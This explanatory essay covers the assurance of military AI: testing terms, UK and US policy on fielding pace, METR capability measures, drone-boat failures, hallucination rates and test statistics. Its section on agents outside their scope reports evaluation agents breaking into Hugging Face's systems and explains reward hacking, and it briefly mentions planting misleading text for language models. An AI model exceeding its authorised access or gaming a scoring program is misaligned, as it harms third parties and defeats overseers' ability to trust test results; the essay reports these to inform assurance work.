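# Assuring Military AI: How to Field It Neither Too Soon Nor Too Late

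## What is assurance of military AI, and why does its pace matter?

Assurance of military AI means gathering evidence about an AI system meant for the armed forces and arranging it into an argument, so that whoever decides on the system's use knows how much confidence it deserves. These systems do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as sorting personnel records, drafting plans, picking out objects in sensor feeds and steering vehicles. Most learned to do so from data. Armed forces have long tested equipment before fielding it (issuing it for real operations). AI makes this testing harder because nobody can write down in full what a learned program should do, and the program may change every few months.

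Assurance means having grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. This definition comes from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them at the Pentagon's AI office. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, uses the term for the activity that produces this result, and says at the outset that assurance falls short of a guarantee. Under both definitions, a person must still decide how much confidence is enough.

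### The terms, in one example

Suppose an army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video and draws a box round each one for an analyst.

Dstl uses "test" to mean a pass-or-fail check of a single function, such as whether the software finds at least 90 of the 100 lorries in a set of daylight clips. The clips must differ from those the software learned from, because it could pass by recalling those clips and still fail on new ones. An evaluation combines many such tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement.

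Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the user's actual need. Software that detects nine in ten lorries in daylight passes verification if that was the written requirement, but it fails validation if the analysts needed to know whether a column moved overnight. Official texts often group test, evaluation, verification and validation together as TEVV.

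The operating domain is the set of conditions for which developers have designed and tested the system. Here it might be daylight, farmland, one type of camera, a certain range of heights, and vehicles that nobody has tried to hide. For British defence projects, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires developers to demonstrate performance across the whole domain, including its edges, and safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. It acknowledges that no one can expect reliability outside the domain or guarantee freedom from error within it. An opponent can push the software out of its domain by throwing netting over his lorries, even if the drone does not change course.

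The American military standard that Kapusta and colleagues adopt defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Suppose the software misses one lorry in ten and sometimes boxes a farm trailer by mistake. The army adds controls: an analyst checks every box and also watches a sample of the footage where the software found nothing. The residual risk is what remains once those controls are in place and working. The risk owner is the named person who accepts that risk and answers for it. Under the British directive, risk owners also judge whether the evidence is adequate. Where it is uncertain, they must understand the uncertainty and explain the resulting risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

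### Who decides, and on what evidence

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused roles. Testers generate data, and evaluators judge it against stated criteria. Decision-makers, typically outside the test organisation, then weigh that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule to determine whether to field the system. A test team can therefore report that the vehicle finder misses one lorry in ten, and a commander with no other way to watch a road can still reasonably want it.

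In Britain, largely the same people make decisions about AI as about other military equipment. According to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy statement that accompanied the UK Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the heads of the main defence organisations are the senior duty holders for safety, and they designate the people who manage activities that could endanger life. The Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces safety regulations and provides independent assurance. Every new weapon also goes through a legal review under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Higher residual risk requires more senior approval, in exceptional cases from ministers.

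American programmes that buy software write a test strategy under two Pentagon instructions, one on software acquisition and one on test and evaluation. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), these instructions are less specific where AI differs most from other software: how to set a pass mark for a system whose output varies randomly, how to identify the conditions in which it works, and how to evaluate it when those conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers these points.

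Dstl describes two kinds of evidence. The first concerns how the developers worked, including their procedures, records and past performance. The second concerns the finished product, mainly test results and experience in service. For a conventional system, engineers break a broad aim into exact smaller requirements, test each one, and use the results to draw a conclusion about the whole system. With AI, no one can specify which patterns of pixels make a lorry, so thousands of labelled pictures serve as part of the specification, and the separate pieces of evidence are harder to combine into such a conclusion.

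Assurance then has to rely more on tests of the finished product. In its directive, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that designers who cannot explain an individual output can still learn from TEVV how risky the system is overall. According to Richard and colleagues, this works only if testers can bound the system's possible behaviours well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though they do not have to list every behaviour in advance. A vehicle finder with one camera and a fixed task comes fairly close to meeting that condition, but many newer military AI systems do not.

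### Four kinds of military AI

Sorting the ministry's AI by what happens when a system is wrong gives four kinds. This is more useful for assurance than the ministry's own sorting by purpose or form.

Errors in office tools affect paperwork. For example, a language model that helps with personnel matters may produce an unfair shortlist. Someone can usually correct it, though perhaps too late for the officer who lost the post. The ministry's directive covers office tools that the department acquires for a specific defence need. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office assistants when their results have little consequence.

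Decision-support systems cause harm when a person believes their wrong output and acts on it. The vehicle finder is one such system, and so is the planning software that soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out in Exercise Spring Storm in May 2021. According to the ministry, that was the first use of AI on a British Army operation. The directive warns that the mistakes of digital systems in general can be harder to notice than those of a machine that moves, because their output is typically not physical, and that a plausible wrong answer from a language model may lead an operator into a poor decision.

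An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools or equipment. If an agent uses the vehicle finder's boxes to redirect a second drone, search a database and draft a list of targets, one false box affects every step that follows. Richard and colleagues point out that repeated trials mean something different in such a chain, because each step's output is the next step's input. An agent with a memory may also differ from the one that testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has declared a change. Such systems are on their way into service. In June 2026 the United States Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

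The last group is weapons and vehicles that act on their own, where an error can be an irreversible collision or strike. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by setting limits beforehand instead of watching in real time. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than any human could react. In such a case no operator can correct a mistake in time, so confidence has to rest on the limits and on evidence from before the engagement.

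The same detection software could belong to any of the last three kinds, and one miss in ten might be tolerable in an analyst's aid but not in a missile. Dstl notes that a handful of systems used briefly may need less assurance than thousands used for years.

### Too soon and too late

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), a report on the senior officers who oversee responsible AI across the department, says that without appropriate assurance the armed forces may field a system too soon, while it is "still unsafe", or too late, "missing valuable opportunities". Dstl had used nearly the same words four years earlier.

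If the army fields the vehicle finder too soon, analysts come to rely on its boxes, stop looking hard at footage without any, and miss a column under netting. If the army fields it too late, the same analysts spend another year watching raw video, get tired, and miss a column anyway. The loss from delay is much harder to see. An accident happens on a particular date, and in Britain the Defence Accident Investigation Branch may look into it, but there is no equivalent when a useful tool sits in a test centre.

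The ministry traces both errors to a lack of assurance. I think this explanation is incomplete, because collecting evidence can cause delay just as weak evidence does.

Kapusta and colleagues attribute the Pentagon's slow adoption of many AI products to uncertainty about development, testing, assurance, acquisition and requirements. This is an insiders' judgement, but it is plausible, because a decision-maker who cannot tell a good system from a bad one has reason to hold both back. But more assurance needs more evidence, which Dstl acknowledges costs more. At some point, another month of trials protects the army from fielding a system too soon only by making it field the system too late.

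That point depends partly on how well the present method works. The ministry's directive allows a team to argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the technology or human judgement it replaces. If tired analysts miss two lorries in ten, for example, a team could argue for a tool that misses one. But the directive forbids teams to adopt AI at all where the difficulties of assurance present too much risk.

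### The 2022 strategy and the reply

The argument over pace became public in Britain on 15 June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The ministry promised to adopt AI "at pace and scale". It wanted to develop, test and deploy new algorithms faster than its adversaries, and to be willing to tolerate more risk. It also conceded that AI presents fundamentally different testing challenges from earlier equipment, and called this a significant risk to its own objectives. In response, it planned to pioneer new approaches to testing, build live and virtual test facilities, and write a comprehensive framework for assurance and certification. These measures had to deliver safe systems at "the pace of relevance", which meant within hours for some algorithms.

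The strategy called for mature techniques in finance, logistics and maintenance to spread quickly, while newer and riskier military uses would start in the research programme.

About a week later Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, gave a friendly but pointed reply. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, and at two other research centres, and they had commented on parts of the drafts. They welcomed the commitments and put six questions to the ministry:

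- How will existing safety and assurance processes need to adapt to AI?
- How will the ministry balance deployment "at pace" with the need for fundamentally new assurance processes?
- How will it choose the right level of technology for each use?
- How will it find people with expertise in safety and ethics, as well as in building AI?
- Who will be responsible for safety and ethics, and who outside the ministry will hold it to account?
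- How will it identify and manage extreme risks?

They argued that using AI to Britain's benefit is not always the same as deploying it as fast as possible. Existing methods often cannot establish how a modern AI system will behave in a safety-critical role, so giving leaders a sound sense of its reliability may take "strategic patience". The right pace depends on what the systems can and cannot do. They also asked how the ministry was checking that current AI was reliable enough to offer a real advantage.

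The obvious objection is that opponents will not wait, and the strategy predicted that adversaries would use AI in ways Britain would consider unsafe. Whittlestone and colleagues hoped that British caution might help set international standards and make premature deployment by adversaries less likely. This is the weakest part of their reply, since they give little reason why a hostile state would follow. Their question about real advantage is harder to dismiss, because an unreliable system may leave its owner worse off however fast the opponent moves. They also observed that a simple statistical model with fixed parameters is very different from a system that keeps learning after deployment. If so, the right pace depends on the system and its use.

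The two sides disagreed about red lines. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted the UK Ministry of Defence to set some in advance. The ministry had argued in its policy statement that early self-imposed limits would risk being arbitrary and soon out of date, and that safe outcomes come from good processes. It kept to that view in its 2024 directive, which doesn't list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in the ministry's view, compliance depends on how a system does its job. But the process it preferred to red lines was not yet complete. In the directive's cover note, officials described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

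Since then the pressure for speed has grown. In a letter of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months. They aimed to make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, available "as soon as possible" at every level of secrecy. They also promised to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier for any task. If capabilities double every four months, they will double three times during a year-long evaluation, and by the end the armed forces will probably want a different model.

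## What can today's AI systems do, and where do they fail in military use?

The ministry's figure of four months can be compared with the work of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and then checks whether a model can finish it. In about six years, the best models have progressed from software tasks that take a person seconds to ones that take hours. AI's record in military use is much more uneven, and several of the failures are of kinds that the usual equipment tests do not reveal.

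### What the best models can do

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

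A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long a model can work unattended. The timings come from people new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer two hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a long horizon in programming is little evidence of how well a model can plan a river crossing.

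In January METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse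 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Some military tasks are like this, such as checking a supply plan against the number of available lorries. But judging an enemy commander's intentions is much closer to the tasks on which the models did badly.

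### What traditional testing takes for granted

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the US Air Force, explains why an experienced test organisation can struggle with AI-enabled systems. The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft is safe to fly and meets its technical specification. Operational testing then checks whether typical crews can carry out its mission in conditions as close as possible to combat. The aircraft must pass both phases before it is cleared for fielding, and returns to developmental work if it fails either.

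The committee concluded that these processes had worked well for most weapons for 70 years but fail for AI because they were not designed for it. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test AI and keep it working, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this."

The two-phase method gives a sound answer when five assumptions hold:

- Engineers can trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it.
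- The version that testers examined is the version that goes into service.
- Test conditions represent the conditions of use.
- Failures are independent, so one failure does not make another more likely.
- Behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in service.

These assumptions never hold perfectly, even for a conventional aircraft, whose software also changes and whose pilots also meet unexpected weather. Engineers can usually keep the deviations small, but AI makes them large.

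### Reliability in tests and at work

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the longest METR can measure.

A failure rate of one in five may be acceptable to a programmer who checks the result before using it, but not to a navy whose boats have to avoid each other. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects, but has not shown, that the trend at higher reliability is similar. The next section covers how many trials such a claim needs.

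The figures fall again when models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

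Naam, a critic of fast forecasts, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, which includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The task lengths he projected from a general index of model capability were 33 to 41 times as long.

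Part of that gap comes from the human timings, since a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer takes. Accounting for this still leaves a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam's estimates depend on how the companies judged the length of each task, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The direction of the gap is more certain, because OpenAI sells these agents and has little commercial reason to understate their success.

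METR's test conditions do not represent those of a military headquarters. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when assessors judged the work as a whole. Headquarters staff work is messy in this way because it draws on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and knowledge of the people involved.

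### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

Image recognition fails for a related reason. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It gave the example of a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained nothing like it. Such an error is much more serious when the label informs a decision about a target than when it sorts a photo album.

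Suppose the vehicle finder from the previous section learned from footage of farmland in summer. Testers who draw their clips from the same collection will get good results, but they will learn little about how well the system works in snow. More varied training data reduces this problem, and image models have improved since the committee wrote. But developers cannot collect pictures of a vehicle the enemy has not yet built or a disguise it has not yet tried.

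An opponent can raise the miss rate by choosing the conditions. Suppose the software misses 8% of ordinary lorries and 90% of lorries under a certain netting, and that 2% of the lorries in the test clips have such netting. The overall miss rate is just under 10%, the one in ten that the test team reported. Once the opponent discovers the weakness and covers every lorry with the netting, the software misses nine in ten. The test result was a correct average for the clips, but it no longer applies because the opponent has changed the proportion of lorries under netting.

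Besides simple measures such as netting, an opponent may tamper with the data from which a system learns, plant misleading text where a language model will read it, or cut off an input altogether. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises Reuters reporting that Ukrainian military personnel found that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Anduril, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Although jamming does not fool a model as a disguise does, it also limits the value of test results, because a trial without jamming provides little evidence of how a drone will perform when jammed.

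### Invented answers

Language models sometimes make false statements as fluently as true ones, an error researchers call hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) measured it with 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia articles, which were presumably in most large models' training data. One question asked who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Thirteen models answered from memory. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also marked all the answers, with about 96% accuracy. Answers it could not verify counted as wrong.

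The results for five of the models, converted to outcomes per 100 questions and rounded, were as follows.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 53 | 43 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 32 | 12 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 30 | 18 | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 | 13 | 73 | 85% |

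Which model is best depends on what the user needs. GPT-4o gave the most right answers, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong ones as the largest Llama model, which declined to answer more than half of the questions. An intelligence officer who can check every answer might prefer GPT-4o, while one who has no time to check would be safer with the Llama model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet also made more errors on obscure subjects, which include much of what a headquarters needs to know, such as the load limit of a rural bridge.

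Longer answers had the same weakness. When the thirteen models wrote at least a paragraph on a topic, Wikipedia supported 71% of the individual claims from GPT-4o, the best performer, and 38% of those from the weakest model.

These figures have since entered the military debate in a misleading form. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the range of 27 to 85% as the rate for "frontier models", and add that models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. But the tests covered models from 2024, and the 85% rate came from a small model that was not at the frontier even then. The range is therefore not a sound estimate of the error rate for the systems the Pentagon runs in late 2026. A tool that searches documents before it answers may also do better than a model working from memory, but an army would have to measure that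 with its own documents and questions. The trade-off between declining to answer and answering wrongly is more likely to last than the specific rates, because a developer can move a model along it in either direction.

Language models' invented answers break the assumption that engineers can trace requirements to parts of the design. If a conventional fire-control computer gives a wrong range, engineers can look for the faulty sensor or line of code, repair it, and show that the repair meets the requirement. A language model has no specific part responsible for answering who relieved MacArthur. Engineers can measure how often it makes errors, but they cannot locate the source of an error and show that they have removed it. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes this loss of traceability in its directive.

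### Changes after the test

The table includes two versions of the 70B Llama model. The newer version gave 40 right answers in every 100, up from 30, so a buyer who looked only at that column would have welcomed the update. But wrong answers rose from 18 to 40, because the newer version declined to answer far less often. Staff who had learned to trust the old version whenever it gave an answer would have been misled more often by the new one.

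In practice, the fielded version of an AI system may differ from the one that was tested. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow AI that the Pentagon has used for years, which does one task and stays fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They call the older approach "test now, deploy forever". METR's experience suggests how much work it takes to test each new version. Its runs should in theory take about a day, but repairs, restarts and human review typically extend the process to at least one to two weeks, and it covers only one kind of ability.

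The National Academies committee expected change to be both necessary and unavoidable. A model that meets new conditions has to learn from them, so its owners need equipment that records what went wrong, a way to send the data back, and tests of the new version under both old and new conditions. Many commercial tools for this work are designed for a constant, fast data link. Units near the front often lack one, so different units could end up with different versions of the same model.

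### Failures that arrive together

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. METR found a mixture of the two in an agent running on GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

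The difference affects how much reliability an agent can gain by retrying. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would leave only one task in 64 unsolved. With the pattern METR found, about a third stay unsolved however often the agent tries. A second copy of the same model is also a poor check on the first, because it is likely to fail on the same tasks.

The US Navy saw a physical version of this in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the episode, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of its account. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. According to The Daily Upside's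 summary, more than a dozen boats idled.

Conventional reliability calculations often treat vehicle failures as independent. If each of the 30 boats had an independent one-in-ten chance of idling, the probability that 13 or more would idle on the same occasion would be about two in a million. But the boats shared their software, so the same problem could stop many of them at once. Engineers have long known about such common causes of failure, such as a power supply shared by several machines. In a fleet that runs the same software, a common cause is the first thing to suspect when many vehicles fail together.

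### The drone boats of 2025

Two more accidents that summer involved boats from BlackSea Technologies, to which the Navy had committed at least $160 million. On 20 August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a July test off California. While officials worked on the software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had built one boat and its competitor Saronic the other. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. In another test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers got the captain out of the water.

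A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. If it is right, the accidents are another case of requirements that do not correspond to individual parts. An engine controller and an autonomy program can each meet their own specification even though neither specification says that a boat under tow must not accelerate.

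In April, before these accidents, the Navy's drone-boat office publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels. BlackSea was producing dozens of boats a month. Two people told Reuters that after the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its organisers chose, so the April event was a weak basis for predicting what the boats would do in another exercise, alongside another company's vessel.

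People can disagree about how much these episodes count against the boats. Anduril responded to the press reports by saying "We do fail … a lot". A commentator at Semafor thought that if occasional failure in testing was the worst charge against the company, it was doing very well. That argument has merit, because all three incidents happened in tests and exercises, where a navy should want to find such faults, and a programme with no failures in testing has probably not tested hard enough.

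The defence is weaker where people were at risk or where production went further than the evidence justified. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Navy personnel wrote in a routine follow-up report on the May exercise that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added an unusual written warning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Failure in a test is useful only if the people running the test know beforehand what might fail and the buyer can still change the order afterwards.

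### Agents outside their authorised scope

The most serious agent incident of 2026 also happened during a test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

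The incident is limited evidence about how military agents would behave. Evaluators had given these agents a cybersecurity task, so breaking into computers was close to their assignment, and the incident does not show how often an agent that plans fuel deliveries would leave its task. It does show that a leading AI developer can fail to contain its own agents in a test. OpenAI seems to have taken the failure seriously. The working time it documents for safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, and grew significantly faster after the incident.

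An agent that stays inside its test can still produce a misleading result. Testers assume that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in service, but this holds only if the agent earns its score by doing the task. It may instead exploit a weakness in the scoring program, which developers call reward hacking. METR searches for reward hacking with software and has several people review each suspicious run. There is no scoring program in service, so a score obtained by exploiting one does not indicate what the agent will do for a commander.

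### What has worked

The drone boats did better in 2026. On 17 July, during the multinational exercise RIMPAC, American sailors drove a BlackSea-type boat with an explosive warhead into the side of the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned assault ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the warhead worked as designed and left a substantial hole at the waterline. A second boat filmed the strike and the missile hits that followed, giving the Navy close-up pictures of the damage without putting a crew nearby.

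The result is real, but it is evidence about unmanned boats more than about AI. The same article describes American trials of a radio-controlled bomb boat in 1944 and 1945, including an early test that sank a freighter in two minutes. Ukraine's boats, which Reuters credits with effectively neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The American programme aims to build swarms that move without human command, at up to a few million dollars per boat. Success with a remote-controlled boat shows that the hull, engine and warhead work, but it doesn't test the autonomy those swarms would need.

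Long voyages come closer to testing it. On 30 June 2025 engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy technology centre, launched a small unmanned vessel called Lightfish from South Carolina to cross the Atlantic. They said they wanted to prove they could command and control such a craft across an ocean and across the boundaries between regional commands. That ability is useful, but this account comes from the organisation that ran the voyage.

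The Navy is also buying larger unmanned vessels. In September 2026 it announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium-sized unmanned ships, at around $40 million each according to Ceder (2026), *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*. A month later Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the first deployment of a drone vessel of this class. These purchases show that the Navy expects a benefit, but they do not measure any actual benefit.

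To measure a benefit, someone, preferably not the seller, has to compare the new method with the old one on the same task. The evidence for faster target selection comes closest to meeting this standard. Kane and Chaudhry report that American forces, using Claude within the Maven targeting system, generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct, or how much of the increase came from the AI.

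Other claimed benefits have less evidence to support them. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's directive lists faster planning, streamlined supply and less danger to people in reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of AI's potential. These benefits are plausible, but the foreword gives no measurements. OpenAI's success rates are the company's own estimates, though it deserves credit for publishing unflattering ones.

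Some performance claims come only from the supplier. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026) is a company press release. It reports that a sonar system repeatedly detected an underwater drone in a channel, and that the track reached a Navy operator's screen within seconds. A navy deciding whether to rely on the system would need to know how many drones it missed, how many alarms were false, and whether the drones' operators were trying to avoid detection.

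Exercises with the fleet could supply such figures. Richards (2026), in *Prototype Warfare*, describes seven companies that took different unmanned ships to sea in the summer of 2026. The Navy had asked for vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves with up to 25 tonnes of cargo. Richards argues that a ship which completes that distance has demonstrated its engineering, but that only repeated work beside destroyers and supply ships will show how commanders can use it when communications degrade. He would let that experience change the requirement. This is a sensible way to address test conditions that do not represent use, provided that the crews record every time a person had to step in. Without that record, evaluators could not tell whether the software completed a voyage on its own or relied on repeated help from a sailor ashore.

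## How much testing shows that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose the crews keep that record, and the software completes 20 voyages without anyone stepping in. Software that fails on one voyage in eight would still do this about 7% of the time, so the record supports only a modest claim about reliability. It is simple to calculate how many clean trials a stronger claim needs. The harder problem is that real trials are rarely as independent, or as typical of war, as the calculation requires.

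### The zero-failure rule

Take a system that fails on a proportion p of its trials, and suppose that no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that isn't good enough, the tester wants this last probability to be small. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of being fooled has a confidence, C, of 95%, and needs enough trials that

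(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle finder misses fewer than 1 lorry in 100, the team needs 299 trials without a miss. To claim fewer than 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of trials is approximately 3 divided by the claimed maximum miss rate. At 99% confidence, the 1-in-100 claim requires 459 trials. METR would need about 300 tasks of similar length to establish a 99% time horizon with 95% confidence.

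*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is good, which also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

### What one failure costs

If one trial fails, the tester needs the probability that a bad system with failure rate p would fail at most once in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The second term includes a factor of n because the single failure could occur on any of the n trials. Setting this probability to 5% gives a larger n than when no trial fails, and the same method extends to two failures.

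| Failures seen | Trials to claim under 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

A team has to fix the number of failures it will allow before it starts testing. If it planned 299 trials and saw one failure, it can claim only a failure rate below about 1.6 in 100. Running another 174 trials and declaring a pass if there are no more failures would give the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

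A test that allows no failures also often rejects good systems. A system twice as good as required, failing an average of once in 200 trials, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A system ten times as good as required has a 74% chance, which rises to 92% if the team instead runs 473 trials and allows one failure.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two errors for language models: certifying an unreliable model, and withholding a safe and useful one. They correspond, respectively, to the UK Ministry of Defence's "too soon" and "too late". In this example, 174 more trials make the second error much rarer without making the first more likely.

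### Three thousand images from thirty flights

Suppose the vehicle finder makes no mistakes on 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 flights. This is weaker evidence for an error rate below 1 in 1,000 than 3,000 independent images would give. Images from one flight share the same light, ground and camera, and often the same lorries, so the hundredth image from a flight adds much less evidence than the first.

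Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of images per flight. The correlation ρ is 0 if images from one flight are no more alike than images from different flights, and 1 if every image from a flight gives the same result. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the same correction to AI evaluation. With ρ at 0.1 and 100 images per flight, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9, so 3,000 images are worth about 275 independent ones. That is fewer than the 299 needed even for a claim of 1 in 100. The 275 is approximate because the formula strictly applies to the precision of an average.

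The team should fly more often and keep fewer images from each flight, because more images from the same flights would hardly help. At this correlation, images from 30 flights never give more information than 300 independent images, however many the team takes. But 3,000 images from 300 flights, ten from each, give as much information as nearly 1,600 independent images.

The team also needs a value for ρ. It can't estimate one from a run without failures, because every image has the same result, so it must borrow a value from earlier trials in which the software did fail. Thirty flights are few for this purpose. *GYROval* notes that the usual corrections for grouped data understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

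If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more clean tests can eventually lower confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who needs to claim that some software fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The assessor is 75% confident beforehand that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, but allows some chance that one test result affects the next. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the claim rises but eventually falls, because an extremely long clean run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the scoring misses failures.

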